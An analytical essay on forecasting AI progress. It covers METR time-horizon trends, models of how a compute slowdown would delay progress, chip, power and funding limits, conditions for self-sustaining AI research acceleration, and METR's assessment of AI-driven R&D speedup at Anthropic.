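The newest values are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR may skip some releases because its staff time is limited.

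For forecasts several years ahead, an error in the growth rate matters much more than an error in today's horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, extrapolates from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to the date when a model will reach one month of human work, which is about eight doublings away. If each doubling takes 218 days, that date is in late 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release. If each takes 131 days, it is in late 2027. Halving the estimate of o1's horizon would delay the date by one doubling, or 131 to 218 days.

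Success on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

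Part of that gap arises because METR times people with general skills, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even then, a gap of three to four times would remain. A constant gap of 33 times would delay the trend by only about five doublings, or less than two years at the recent rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, since the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Five months is a short period, but these are some of the only data on work that nobody designed as a test.

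### How a compute slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which extra computing power helps in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it lets researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. They assume that the time horizon, *Y*, follows a power law,

*Y* = constant × (*A* × *C*)^γ

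where *C* is training compute and *A* is the accumulated algorithmic gain, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute, once the model has settled into steady growth. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate *g*, then

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + *r*) × *g*

where *r* is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experiment compute, and all growth rates are logarithmic. If *g* halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too.

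To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the time horizons lay close to a straight line with a slope, γ, of about 0.45. At that slope, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The largest models showed some signs of levelling off, and two families are not much evidence.

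OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025, imply that its computing power will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With these forecasts, the model gives a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

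Whitfill and colleagues also relaxed some of their assumptions. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But if the returns to compute diminish, and there are hints of this in the largest models, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

These dates are already outdated because they extend the older seven-month trend. At the faster rate since 2023, models would reach a one-month horizon before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the slowdown would delay longer tasks instead. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress on their own.

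### A worked scenario

In the earlier example, training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 12× a year. If compute growth drops to 2× and algorithmic efficiency still grows 3×, effective compute grows 6× a year. In logarithmic terms that is 28% slower, because ln 6 is 28% less than ln 12.

The slowdown is larger if algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, as the biggest past gains probably did. When compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year, its logarithmic rate halves. If half of the algorithmic gain depends on compute growth, that part halves too, and algorithmic progress falls from 3× to about 2.3× a year. Effective compute then grows 4.6× a year, a logarithmic rate 39% lower than before.

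| Share of algorithmic gain that depends on compute growth | Algorithmic growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Slowdown | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3× | 12× | | 7.4 months |
| None | 3× | 6× | 28% | 10 months |
| Half | 2.3× | 4.6× | 39% | 12 months |
| All | 1.7× | 3.5× | 50% | 15 months |

The last column uses the slope from Whitfill and colleagues. It starts at a doubling time of 7.4 months, which matches METR's original trend but not the faster trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. With the same slope, the faster trend would require effective compute to grow about 70× a year. Post-training may have raised the time horizon far more than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply, or the slope may be too low for reasoning models.

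### Chips, power and money

Even the slower rate in the scenario is fast growth. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year, a developer has to increase its spending about 1.5× a year to double its compute annually, and about 3× a year to quadruple it.

The supply of chips sets the clearest limit on how long the faster rate can last. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their use grew 4× a year while the total grew at its recent rate of 2.6×, their use would reach the total sometime between autumn 2028 and autumn 2029. Google and Meta won't give up their own chips, so the three companies' growth would have to slow before then. But if the total grew 3.3× a year, as an older estimate has it, they could keep growing 4× a year into the 2030s.

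Memory, which makes up most of the cost of an AI chip's components, could also run short. If memory production grows too slowly, extra processors won't help much, especially for running models. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which suggests that supply was already tight.

Electricity becomes a problem at about the same time. If the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres keeps tripling each year, it will go from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 51 three years later, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Local opposition makes it harder to build this capacity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The paper puts cancelled projects at $85 billion over three years, which is less than OpenAI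 would spend on computing in two years at the rate it plans for 2026. So far opposition has probably delayed the industry's construction more than it has limited the total built.

AI companies have found money more easily than CSET expected. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. If OpenAI's planned computing budget of $50 billion for 2026 kept growing at its current rate of a little over threefold a year, it would reach nearly $500 billion in 2028 and about $1.5 trillion in 2029. Investors might fund the 2028 budget if revenue keeps growing several-fold each year. The 2029 budget would require AI to bring in money on a scale that no company has approached.

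### Can AI research speed itself up?

Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 6× a year instead of 3× to make up for the slowdown in the scenario. AI systems that help with research might make this possible through a feedback loop, in which better models help researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms produce still better models.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much of each improvement carries through to the next round. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. That happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

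- the return to research, meaning how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows
- the effect of more capable AI on research effort
- the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly 3× a year. They use 6.5 for the third quantity, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second quantity must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

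They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. At that rate, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research output by about 0.6%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

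Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop further below the threshold, but they also think AI's contribution per point is rising. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the guess in Epoch AI's review, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. The same 9% would then be enough, so uncertainty about past algorithmic progress is large enough to change whether the loop reaches the threshold.

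### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli reaches a more favourable result with a different model. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing. A self-sustaining acceleration needs fast enough growth in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need a human limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same stock of chips has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

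Each condition requires a ratio above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year (equivalent to 2.5×) by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. If tasks differ only in length, and long tasks are as rare in AI research as in METR's task set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for humans, so a human share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. After subtracting the part of horizon growth that came from compute, he gets a ratio of 3.45.

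Capability therefore seems to be growing fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

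The capability ratio is less reliable than it looks because the 60% figure is based on benchmark tasks. If Naam is right that AI improves more slowly on real research work, automation will also progress more slowly.

The efficiency ratio also depends on what counts as a research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues include the chips that researchers use and put the growth rate of all inputs at 1.10. Their figure lowers Tadepalli's efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.84, and his central estimate no longer implies an explosion.

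### Experiments need chips too

Experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing in 2024. They matter because researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it.

Suppose a project takes one week of thinking and programming and one week of waiting for experiments. An AI that does the first part ten times faster cuts the total from 2 weeks to 1.1, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed if the experiments still took a week. But a good researcher can also shorten the second week by designing smaller or more informative experiments. Published estimates of how far research labour can replace experiment compute range from hardly at all to quite easily. Tadepalli's model doesn't include limits on experiment or training compute, so it may make an explosion look easier than it is.

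AI systems that do research also need chips to run. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that went to running AI for internal programming grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI must think this work is valuable, but the chips used for it aren't available for experiments.

Direct tests of AI agents have given modest results. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people had already cut the training time many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each run had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. People spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. The agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements, though newer models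 may do better.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The team's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, they improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

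METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1× to 2.9×, and that the figure falls to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind the leaders, so some of its rapid progress was probably catching up. METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in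 which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

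Employees' estimates are much higher. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A 15% gain for each of the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would compound to about ninefold, so a true 12-fold gain might be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If staff really did 12 times as much useful research, it would be hard to explain why models improved only twice as fast, unless something else, such as experiment compute, was limiting progress.

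People seem to overestimate this kind of gain elsewhere too. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026 and expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff, who know about earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

### Faster and slower forecasts

The fastest forecasts assume that the acceleration at Anthropic will compound. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating it implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. The blogger Zvi takes a similar extrapolation seriously in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and points out that METR saw no clear bottleneck in the coming year. But METR has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible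 bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

If progress stays at twice its old rate, the next three years will bring as much progress as six years at the old rate. If the pace doubles again each year, from 2× to 4× to 8×, they will bring 14 years' worth. METR's data show that Anthropic has sped up, but not which of these paths it is on. Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips, so the acceleration so far doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining.

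Forecasters who expect slower progress think one of the inputs will run short. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that growth in the horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of computing budgets. It still gives a median of three years until AI matches people at most mental work.

| Forecast | Compute | Algorithms | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
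| Cotra's naive extrapolation: superintelligence within a year | No shortage that stops the acceleration | Gains from AI research compound | Use inside AI companies is enough |
| *METR Time Horizons*: median of three years | Reinforcement learning can't keep growing so fast | Return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027 | Not a main factor |
| Whitfill and colleagues: one-month tasks in 2033 | Growth slows from about 2028 | Slow in proportion to compute | Not a main factor |
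| Naam: much slower than the benchmark trends | Not a main factor | Smaller gains on real research than on benchmarks | Messy work limits what AI can do alone |

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both findings can be right, since AI may help greatly as a research assistant well before it can do long tasks alone.

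Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not change most work quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most jobs need. AI could improve rapidly at improving its own training, where a computer can check the result, but much more slowly at work that depends on judgement or on data that companies don't have. Some of the narrow gains are also limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it. Firms would also need time to reorganise around the new models, as they have with the current ones.
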